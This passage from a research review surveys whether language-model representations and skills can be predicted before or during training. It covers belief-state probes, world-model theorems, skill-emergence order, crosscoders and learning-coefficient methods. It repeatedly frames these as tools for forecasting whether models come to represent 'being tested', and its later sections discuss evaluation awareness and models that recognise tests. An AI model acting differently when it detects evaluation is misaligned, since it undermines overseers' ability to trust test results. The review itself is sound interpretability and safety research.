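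Those figures are somewhat weaker evidence for the theory than they appear, because even activations from sequences without long-range structure gave surprisingly high scores for three of the four families of machine. A more demanding check compared how much information each belief state contains beyond the next-token probabilities with how much better the probe did than those probabilities alone. The two generally rose and fell together across machines. The researchers also replaced the belief state in the activations with one from a different history, and the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, the researchers had selected machines that the models could predict well, and the layer where the probe worked best ranged from early to late.

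None of these models was an ideal predictor. The main example, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Its activations contained more information about the belief state than its output used. So a belief state can form without optimal performance, but the theory then can't be used to predict how good the representation will be.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a case closer to ordinary training. He had a language model write 400,000 short documents while he steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a small transformer on the documents alone and probed it for the belief that an ideal observer would hold about the active direction, given the ring and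 the steered model's probabilities.

The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The probe correctly identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. A second transformer, trained on documents where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test, so much of this result did not depend on the ring. However, only the first transformer arranged the eight directions in a ring. The correct order fitted its activations better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, although the ring accounted for just 38% of the variation between them. This is evidence that the way a hidden variable changes over time can shape the geometry of its representation, as can the word co-occurrences that Karkada and colleagues studied.

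Jerpelea thinks that the ring is faint because the planted variable matters little for prediction. The invented example shows how little a network can gain by tracking such a variable. A network that ignores the kind of document and always gives the token probability 0.13 has an average loss at most 0.027 nats per token higher than one that tracks it (a nat is the usual unit of loss). If only one document in 10,000 were a test, ignoring the kind would raise the loss by at most 0.00003 nats. A network with limited capacity would probably do better to learn something else. For a rare variable, the forecaster has to estimate how much a real network would lose by not tracking it, as well as show that an ideal predictor would track it.

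There is little evidence from models trained on natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search in large pretrained models for shapes, such as triangles, that could encode beliefs as probabilities over hidden states. A triangle can also arise when several features each cover a different range of one variable, so the researchers looked for support from both prediction and intervention. They found it for one cluster of features. Good scores on behavioural or probing tests are not conclusive either. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a 2024 warning that models can pass standard tests for a world model and still have an incoherent internal state.

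### World models in capable agents

Tasks other than next-token prediction can also support an argument from necessity. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that pursue goals. It defines a world model as an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and some goals offer a choice between two such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe what the agent does for each goal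 can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The calculation infers a probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3. The agent chooses between two goals that both involve pushing the door 100 times. It achieves one if the door opens at most *r* times, and the other if the door opens more than *r* times. A competent agent chooses "more than" when *r* is 5 and "at most" when *r* is 60. An ideal agent switches at about 30, and dividing this by the 100 pushes gives the probability. A less reliable agent switches somewhere in a band around 30. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula puts the estimate within 0.07 of the true probability.

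Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem holds for any architecture and training method, so a forecaster who was confident about what an agent would be able to do could apply it before training. But its conclusion is about the policy, meaning the choices the agent makes across all possible goals. The estimate of 0.3 comes from comparing many separate choices, and no single activation has to contain it. Richens and colleagues point out that the world model must be encoded somewhere in the activations, because these determine the policy. They don't claim that the agent uses the world model to plan, and their proof doesn't show which layer or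 direction encodes it.

The required knowledge is also incomplete. Richens and colleagues proved that one can infer nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal one, so such an agent need not have a world model. Knowledge of rare events can also be missing. For an event with P = 0.01, and the same *n* and δ as before, the permitted error is about 0.015, so an agent could behave as if the event never happened.

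An agent usually can't observe whether it is being tested, and the original theorem covers only environments in which nothing is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds when some information is hidden. Even so, an agent has to track a hidden fact only if the fact affects how it should act. If the same behaviour succeeds in tests and in ordinary use, the agent can succeed without telling them apart.

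### Deriving the form of a representation

For some mathematical tasks, it is possible to derive the form of the representation as well. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that a small transformer trained on this task turns each number into an angle and adds numbers by combining rotations. For numbers *a* and *b* on a clock with *p* hours, it gives each possible answer *c* a score built from terms like

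cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency of the wave. The term is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Researchers call these waves Fourier features.

The task itself doesn't require waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed a network that gets every sum right without concentrating on particular frequencies. To explain why training finds waves, they added the principle that training favors solutions with a large margin. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of a wrong one, on the example where this gap is smallest. If training includes a very small penalty on large weights, the best solutions approach the largest margin possible for weights of a given total size.

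Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input. They proved that when the margin is the largest possible under a particular measure of weight size, each active neuron uses a wave of a single frequency, and that every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

Each neuron uses a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce its average contribution to the margin. A neuron has three sets of weights, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output, and each set can be written as a mixture of waves. The neuron's average contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the three sets. The sum of the squared strengths is fixed, so splitting the weights equally between two frequencies divides every strength by √2 and every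 product by about 2.8. The two products add up to 71% of what a single frequency would give.

Networks trained on a 71-hour clock matched the prediction. It was also nearly right when the researchers switched to a more common type of neuron and the usual weight penalty, which the proof doesn't cover. The dominant frequency then accounted for about 90% of a typical neuron's input weights.

This derivation came after Nanda's discovery, so it explains a known structure. It also describes only where training should end up, not how it gets there. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses the path for a similar two-layer network, in which the frequencies appear one at a time, but calls a precise theoretical explanation of their emergence an open problem. A derivation of this kind for a representation of "being tested" would need an exact description of the task and a proven account of which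 solutions training tends to reach in a large transformer, and neither exists.

### When an easier feature will do

Without a theorem about which solutions training tends to produce, a forecaster might get a clue from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. Before training, a linear probe on the upper layers of a randomly initialised network could read colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that could be predicted perfectly from either of two of these features.

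The networks represented colour more strongly than shape when the two were paired, and shape more strongly than texture. Before training, a probe could also decode colour most easily and texture least easily. In some layers, training made the weaker feature of the pair harder to decode, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

An easy feature can even displace a more predictive one. In another experiment, the inputs were 32-bit strings. One half of each string contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the feature in the other half required combining bits nonlinearly. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy one, so it was less accurate than it could have been.

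Hermann and Lampinen suggest that probing an untrained network can help predict which features a model might use, and it takes little compute. They tested this on image classifiers and a small network for bit strings, so the method may not carry over to language models, where the training objective rewards many features at once. Representations of easy features were also more alike across training runs, which should make them easier to predict.

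An argument from necessity can fail because the forecaster names the wrong variable. If nearly every test in the training text has numbered questions with answer options, a network can predict those documents well by tracking the format, without needing to represent anything more.

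## Do models acquire skills and concepts in a predictable order?

A developer who expects a representation to form also needs to know when it will form. Nobody can calculate this from the task alone, but other models may help. If all language models acquired skills in the same order, a developer could check which skills a partly trained model has and predict which should come next. Researchers can look for such an order in open models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. So far, skills seem to appear in a fairly stable order across models, but at different points in training.

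### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. It holds that models learn skills in a consistent order during pretraining, and learn a composite skill after the simpler skills it combines. They wrote 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks include copying a string, turning "run" into "running", translating a word and naming a country's capital. Most of the composite tasks chain simple ones. For example, to turn "run" into "RUNNING", a model has to form the gerund and capitalize every letter.

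They gave these tasks to models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360, which includes Amber and Crystal. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training (Pythia's training ended at 300 billion). They dated each task's emergence by when the model's accuracy reached a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

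Every model learned copying and simple coreference, such as working out whom "she" refers to, early. Models then learned to change the case of letters, then to produce word forms such as plurals, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic and many of the composite tasks late or not at all.

The researchers ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model, then correlated the rankings for each pair of models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. (The paper describes nine models, but this comparison has ten.) As a rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.81 means that about four out of five pairs of tasks emerge in the same order in both models, compared with half if the orders were unrelated.

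The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. The last column below uses a relative threshold, which places emergence at the first checkpoint where a model reaches 80% of its own best score on the task.

| Models compared | Correlation, fixed threshold | Correlation, relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | 0.87 | 0.63 |
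| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 410M and OLMo-2 13B | 0.64 | 0.16 |

With relative thresholds, the mean correlation falls to about 0.5, and for some pairs the correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues think this is because a relative threshold can be very low. If a model's best score on a task is 10% and the threshold is 80% of that, the model counts as having acquired the skill when it still gets 92% of the items wrong.

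That seems right, but a fixed threshold can also exaggerate the agreement. The researchers put all the tasks a model never masters into one group at the end of its list, so two models that fail the same tasks will agree more closely. Some of the correlation may just reflect that the same tasks are hard for every model.

The table also shows that size matters more than family in some cases. The smallest OLMo-2 model learns in nearly the same order as a Pythia model of similar size, but in a noticeably different order from the largest OLMo-2. This is a problem for extrapolating from small models to large ones, because the order is least consistent between models of very different sizes.

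The second half of the hypothesis, that components come before composites, held less well. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite emerged no earlier than its components. It came before one component in 19 cases (weak inversions) and before both in three (strong inversions). If three tasks emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time, so 71% is well above chance. However, ties count as successes, and there could be many ties because the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart.

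All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. Liu and colleagues don't explain them, but a shortcut could be responsible. One composite task asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation. "Hello" becomes "hola", so a model that gives the first letter of the English word is right without translating anything. The simple version of the task also includes whole sentences, which may be harder than single words. A model may therefore not need every component skill to do a composite task. In 22 of the 76 cases, a developer who inferred from a missing component that the composite was also missing would have been wrong at some point in training.

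### Predicting one learning curve from others

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change over training without using the model's scores on that task. The method relies on function vectors, which summarise what a model's activations look like while it performs a task. It has four steps:

1. Give the model prompts that contain a few worked examples of the task, and keep only the prompts that it answers correctly.
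2. Record the activations at the last token of each prompt, at one layer, and average them. The result is the task's function vector *v*. (For one of the nine models, the researchers used the outputs of selected attention heads instead.)
3. Compute how similar each pair of tasks is, with K_ij = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ.
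4. Leave out one composite task *c* and estimate its accuracy at training step *t* from the accuracies of the other tasks at the same step.

The estimate in the last step is

â_c(t) = k_c · (K + λI)⁻¹ y_t

where y_t lists the other tasks' accuracies at step *t*, k_c lists their similarities to the missing task, and K holds their similarities to each other. The small constant λ stops the weights from becoming extreme. The formula is a weighted sum of the other tasks' scores, with more weight on similar tasks, and K stops near-duplicates from counting twice.

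Suppose there are only two other tasks, which have almost nothing in common, and the missing task has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.3 to the second. The weights are then close to 0.6 and 0.3. If the model scores 80% on the first task and 40% on the second at some checkpoint, its estimated score on the missing task is about 0.6 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 60%.

The researchers did this for 26 composite tasks, after dropping those with nearly flat curves. The average R² per model ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. In OLMo-2 7B, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English in capital letters, but only 0.51 for translating English into French in capital letters.

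R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which measures whether they have the same shape. A prediction that was always half the true accuracy would still get a perfect 1. Most learning curves rise, so even a crude guess, such as the average curve of the other tasks, would probably score fairly well. The size of the error is more informative, and it averaged 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the mean error across models rose from about 11 points to 24, so much of the accuracy came from the curves of other composite tasks.

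The formula estimates a task's accuracy only at checkpoints where the other tasks' scores are already known, so it doesn't forecast accuracy later in training. To estimate accuracy at 500 billion tokens, for example, it needs the other tasks' scores at 500 billion tokens. It also needs the task's function vector, which comes from prompts that the model already answers correctly, so somebody must have a checkpoint that can do the task. The paper doesn't specify which checkpoint the vectors come from.

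One could try to turn it into a forecast by taking both the similarities and the curves from an earlier model. This assumes that the new model will learn on the same timetable as the old one, which is the baseline any theory of timing has to beat. Liu and colleagues suggest a more modest use, checking whether a model in training is ahead of or behind schedule.

### Following features through pretraining

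Tests of skill show what a model can do, not what it represents. To see representations develop, researchers use crosscoders, the sparse autoencoders that they fit to several checkpoints at once. For every token of a sample text, they record the activations of the same layer at each checkpoint. The crosscoder combines all of these into a single list of feature strengths *f*, then uses that list to rebuild each checkpoint's activations separately:

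activations at checkpoint *t* ≈ Σ f_i × d_i(t) + a constant

Here d_i(t) is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. A feature's strength is shared across checkpoints, but its direction can change. Training penalises the length of d_i(t) whenever the feature is active, so the length shrinks to nearly zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. Plotting that length against training time shows when a feature appears, grows and fades.

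In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 checkpoints each. To check that direction length was a sensible measure, they trained linear probes to predict when each feature was active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

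Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. At about the same point, features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and they rotated more slowly after that. A probe fitted before step 1,000 would therefore be almost useless soon afterwards.

Features that respond to the previous token arose next, at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier research, which found that the induction mechanism depends on the previous-token mechanism. Researchers found this dependency by analyzing how the network computes its answer, which makes it better evidence than a dependency they build into a task.

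The general trend was much weaker. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with when each feature peaked. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing and would hardly help a forecaster predict when a feature will peak.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when features start to matter for behaviour. They tested three models with about a billion parameters each, mainly on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". At each of three checkpoints, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall without a given feature. They then expressed each effect as a share of that feature's total across the checkpoints, so a score of (0, 1, 0) means the feature mattered only at the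 second.

In Pythia, the features that mattered early tended to detect particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later ones detected broader classes, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It then stayed flat until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features it depended on kept changing. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages were replaced by features shared between languages, although Hindi and Arabic shared less.

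Even this simple progression had exceptions. A feature for the word piece "man" had scores of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered early, nearly stopped mattering, and then mattered again. A single emergence time can't describe this pattern. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that the choice of checkpoints affects the results, that labelling features is partly subjective, and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee a causal effect.

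Where features appear in a model may also be irregular. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find when and where semantic features appear. It reports clear thresholds in training time and model size, but also that features unexpectedly reactivated across layers.

All of this is detection after the fact. A crosscoder takes every checkpoint as input, including the last. A developer could fit one to the first half of a training run, but it would have no direction for a feature that hadn't yet formed. (Measures from singular learning theory need only the checkpoint at hand.)

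### When outputs lag behind representations

A model may also learn a skill before its answers show it. The last step in a language model is the unembedding, or readout, a matrix that converts the final activations into a score for each possible next token. This matrix also starts with random values, so the activations may contain the right information before the matrix can turn it into the right word.

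He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, measured this gap by comparing Pythia-6.9B's answers with those of a linear probe on its final activations. They gave the model prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether it scored "are" above "is". By step 512, the probe distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. They then swapped in the unembedding matrices from other intermediate checkpoints, and none did better than chance.

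They also fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix, treating each token's weights at successive checkpoints as the data. In Pythia, the matrix reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. The sharp change that Ge and colleagues saw in the middle layers falls within the same period. So does much of the jump in agreement accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues used to choose their checkpoints. Part of that jump may therefore come from the unembedding matrix getting better at reading out representations the model had already formed.

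An experiment with 31-million-parameter models supports this explanation. In it, He and colleagues changed only how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Raising that speed sixteenfold moved the typical peak of the matrix's features from step 128 to step 32, and the gap between probe and output closed sooner. The models' final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Two training recipes can therefore produce models with nearly the same final loss even though the same skill appears at different steps. However, each recipe was run only once, and the unembedding matrix makes up a far larger share of the parameters in such small models than in large ones.

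The lag probably doesn't explain much of the order that Liu and colleagues found in Pythia, because step 1,600 corresponds to about 3 billion tokens and their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart. The lag matters more for developers who judge very early checkpoints or briefly trained small models by their outputs, since they could conclude that a representation is absent when it has already formed.

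### The same phases in other runs and architectures

If the order depended on the random starting weights, a forecast from one run would be of little use for the next. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, checked this with more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two architectures that process text differently, Mamba and RWKV.

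The researchers compared the probability that each model gave to a word with simple statistics of the training text. At first the predictions followed how common each word is overall, then how often it comes after the previous word, then after the previous two, and so on up to four. Three quantities (word frequency, the frequency of five-word sequences, and similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, and more than half at every point after the earliest steps. Every model went through the same phases. In the models the researchers trained themselves, predictions from different random seeds and even different architectures correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onward.

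In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and others described PolyPythias, which adds nine training runs with different random seeds for each Pythia model of up to 410 million parameters. They found consistent learning phases across seeds and model sizes, though they also reported outlier runs.

The timing of the phases was less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. Counting tokens instead of steps didn't make the timing more consistent, because models trained on about half a million tokens per step generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia models trained on 2 million per step. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that next-word prediction may be the main cause of the phases. If so, the order should also hold in models not yet trained, but a forecaster would still need a way to predict when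 each phase begins. The phases concern the statistics of short word sequences, so they are only weak evidence about abstract concepts.

### Why the order might follow frequency and usefulness

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and others offered a theory of why models might learn skills in a fixed order. They were trying to explain scaling laws, which describe how loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. They proposed that models learn discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which lowers the loss on the tokens where it is needed. In their theory, models first learn the quanta that reduce the total loss most. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount each time it is used, models learn them in order from most to least frequently needed.

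Suppose that the share of tokens that need the *k*-th most common quantum follows a power law:

p_k ∝ 1 / k^(1+α)

A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes avoidable errors on tokens that need the others. The loss from those errors is proportional to the sum of p_k over all *k* greater than *n*, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. The total loss therefore declines smoothly even if the model acquires each skill suddenly.

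The theory also predicts when a model will acquire each quantum. If the model needs τ relevant examples to learn a quantum, it will acquire it after about τ/p_k tokens. With τ = 1,000, a skill that is useful once in a million tokens would take a billion tokens to learn, and one that is useful once in a billion tokens would take a trillion. This is the same kind of calculation as the one based on Merullo and colleagues' thresholds for factual relations.

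Quanta usually differ in how much they reduce the loss, so the order in which they are learned depends on usefulness as well as frequency. In the earlier example of a network that reads exam papers, the network gained less from tracking the kind of document when tests were rarer, so the theory would place that skill later in the order.

The theory is hard to use for forecasting because nobody has a list of the quanta in advance. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have to discover them in models that are already trained, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to skills people would recognise. The theory also treats quanta as independent, so it can't account for some quanta being prerequisites for others.

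The skill orderings only indirectly test whether a skill's frequency in the training data determines when models learn it, since Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the data required each skill. Amber learned mainly from ordinary text and Crystal from a mixture with much more code, yet the orders in which they learned skills correlate at 0.87. If frequency alone determined the order, one might expect the two orders to differ more. But basic skills such as copying may be common enough in both datasets that the mixture doesn't matter.

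### What a forecast of a safety-relevant concept would need

None of these task suites includes evaluation awareness, deception or self-knowledge. Liu et al. tested string operations, translation, arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension, and the crosscoder studies mostly covered grammar. He et al. mention forecasting safety-relevant capabilities only as a possible next step.

To extend the method to evaluation awareness, researchers would first have to propose prerequisites for that awareness. They could reasonably start with the three conditions that Berglund and colleagues set out for situational awareness: knowledge of how developers test models, the ability to recognise a test, and self-location. They would then record the order in which models meet these conditions.

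The dependencies would be much less certain than in a task like turning "run" into "RUNNING", where the researchers know the components because they built the task from them. A model might distinguish tests by their format without knowing that developers test models, just as it might find the first letter of "hola" without knowing Spanish. If many models learned the concepts in the same order, that would be some evidence of a real dependency. Training a model without the data for one supposed prerequisite and checking whether the later concept still forms would give stronger evidence.

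Measuring task accuracy would not be enough either. Heidari and colleagues decoded evaluation awareness from models that rarely mentioned it, so researchers would have to apply probes at every checkpoint and refit them as the directions drift.

The studies described here also follow models only to the end of pretraining, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could create or strengthen a representation of being tested. Researchers have also looked for evaluation awareness in OLMo-3, one of the models in the skill comparison. Even if the studies established an order in open models of this size, a developer would want to apply it to a much larger model, and the correlations were weakest between the smallest and largest models.

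## Can measurements during training show a structure as it forms?

To see what is forming at a given moment in a training run, which a crosscoder can't show, a developer needs a quantity that can be computed from the current weights and that changes when the network starts to work differently. The search for such quantities is a large part of developmental interpretability, a research programme that began in 2023 and is named after developmental biology. Biologists explain an animal's organs partly by how they grew from an embryo, and the programme's founders hoped to explain a trained network by how its parts formed.

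The programme's working hypothesis was that much of a network's learning happens in phase transitions, short periods in which its internal structure changes a lot. Someone who could detect these transitions would know when to inspect the network, and might stop a training run while a dangerous capability was still forming. This method would detect transitions rather than forecast them, although the theory behind the programme also allows some limited forecasts.

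### Why more data can favour a more complex solution

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. The theory's main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss near its value at a given solution.

To define λ, take a solution with loss L and consider all the nearby weight settings with a loss below L + ε. For very small ε, halving ε divides the volume of this region by about 2^λ. With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the region has width 2√ε, so halving ε divides the width by √2, and λ is ½. With a loss of *w*⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, the width is 2ε^¼, and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore means that the weights can change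 in many ways with little increase in loss. Researchers treat such a solution as simple and one with a high λ as complex.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as examples come in. After *n* examples, settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/*n* have lost most of their probability. The volume that remains is roughly proportional to *n*^(−λ), so the total probability near the solution is roughly proportional to e^(−*n*L) × *n*^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this is called the free energy:

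F = *n*L + λ log *n*

This formula leaves out some smaller terms. The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. The first term grows in proportion to *n* and the second only in proportion to log *n*, so the learner can favour a simple solution while data are scarce, but it eventually favours a more accurate one.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 40.

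| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,268 | A |
| 30,000 | 15,103 | 15,112 | A |
| 32,000 | 16,104 | 16,095 | B |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,461 | B |

The two free energies are equal when 0.01*n* = 30 log *n*, which happens at about 31,000 examples. The difference between them is the logarithm of the odds between A and B. At 30,000 examples, A is therefore about 10,000 times as probable as B, and at 32,000, B is more than 6,000 times as probable as A. The learner switches abruptly from A to B even though both free energies change smoothly.

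This forecasts when a switch will occur, but only for someone who already knows both solutions. While the network is at A, its loss and its λ contain no information about B, so the forecaster would have to get B's values from an earlier network that had reached B. Those values would need to be accurate, because if the gap in loss were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the switch would come at about 67,000 examples.

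The other difficulty is that developers don't train networks by Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner can move its probability to B wherever B lies, while gradient descent follows a single path and has to reach B in small steps. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, say that the general connection between Bayesian updating and gradient descent still has to be worked out. They cite a 2023 study by Chen and others in which small autoencoders went through rapid transitions under both kinds of learning, and λ changed suddenly during those transitions. The programme's founders had reason to expect this, since the shape of the loss landscape affects both.

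### Five stages in a small language model

Researchers can't directly calculate the volume of a region in millions of dimensions, so they estimate λ with a random walk. They start from the weights at a checkpoint and take small steps that follow the loss downhill, with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They then subtract the loss at the start from the average loss along the walk and multiply the difference by a constant to get the estimate. Where the loss landscape is flat, the walk barely raises the loss, so the estimate is low.

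In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. The model has two layers and only attention heads, the components that let a transformer bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the curve of λ briefly levelled off. The figures below come from the first version of the study.

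| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Slow further improvement |

The previous-token heads formed before the induction heads that depend on them, the same order that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia. The stages seem to reflect real changes in the model, because the researchers set the boundaries from λ alone and then found that other measures, such as the heads' attention patterns, changed within them. The paper's first version covered a single run of the language model, but the later one reports similar stages with other random seeds. A second method, which follows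 the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, identified steps 7,000 and 17,700, which are close to two of the four boundaries.

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on a regression problem. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, which the model had to work out and apply to a new input. The model first learned to give the best answer possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and in the last two stages specialised in the kind of problem it was trained on. Simpler measures of the landscape's curvature did not clearly show the boundaries between stages.

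The language model's third stage doesn't fit the free-energy account very well. Both the loss and λ fell during this stage, and a solution with lower loss and lower λ has lower free energy at any *n*. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity therefore can't explain why the model reached this solution so late. The delay probably comes from how gradient descent moves.

In principle, a developer watching a live run could compute λ from the current checkpoint alone, but would recognise a stage boundary only after some delay. The researchers found the boundaries by smoothing the whole curve and then looking for places where it levelled off, which one can't identify until some later points are available. They also knew what to look for, having chosen this architecture because earlier work had described its induction heads in detail.

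A single λ for the whole network doesn't show which part is changing either. In 2024, George Wang and others introduced a refined version for single attention heads, which lets only one head's weights vary and keeps all the others fixed. They used it to study how the heads in the same 3-million-parameter model differentiate and specialise (published at ICLR in 2025).

### Linking parts of the network to the data

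A developer would also want to know what kind of text a changing head responds to. Researchers measure this with a susceptibility, which is how much some measure of a network's structure would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular token in a particular context. The term comes from physics, where it describes how much a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field.

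To estimate the susceptibility for an attention head, researchers again use a random walk in which only that head's weights move. At each step they record how much the model's overall loss has risen, and how the loss on the chosen token compares with the average. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two numbers. It shows whether changes to the head that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this token by more or less than average. The 3-million-parameter model has 16 heads, so each token gets a list of 16 susceptibilities.

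When Baker and others analysed these lists in 2025, the strongest pattern of variation accounted for most of the differences between tokens. The second strongest separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens, and heads in the induction circuit from other heads. This second pattern explains only about 2% of the variance in the original model, so someone who didn't already know about induction heads could easily have overlooked it.

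Wang and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning* that researchers have since studied susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. About half of the clusters that Gordon and others found there match sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M. Because the two methods measure different things, this agreement is some evidence that both detect real structure. Researchers have estimated λ in models with billions of parameters, and Wang and Murfet mention preliminary susceptibility results for models of similar size.

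### Choosing data to get a structure

If susceptibilities show how a change in the data alters the network, one can also run the calculation backwards and ask which data would produce a desired change. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. For small changes, the relation is

change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. Suppose that one more unit of code raises the measure for head 1 by 2 and for head 2 by 1, while one more unit of prose raises them by 1 and 3. To raise head 1 by 1 and leave head 2 alone, a developer would add 0.6 units of code and remove 0.2 units of prose. With more kinds of data than heads, there are many solutions, and the method takes the one that changes the data least.

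Wang and Murfet tested this on the induction circuit. They used the second pattern of susceptibilities from the original 3-million-parameter model to identify the tokens tied to the circuit. They then trained four new models at each of four weights, counting errors on those tokens zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, the heads formed earlier, and the models with a weight of four often had three, compared with one or two in the normal models.

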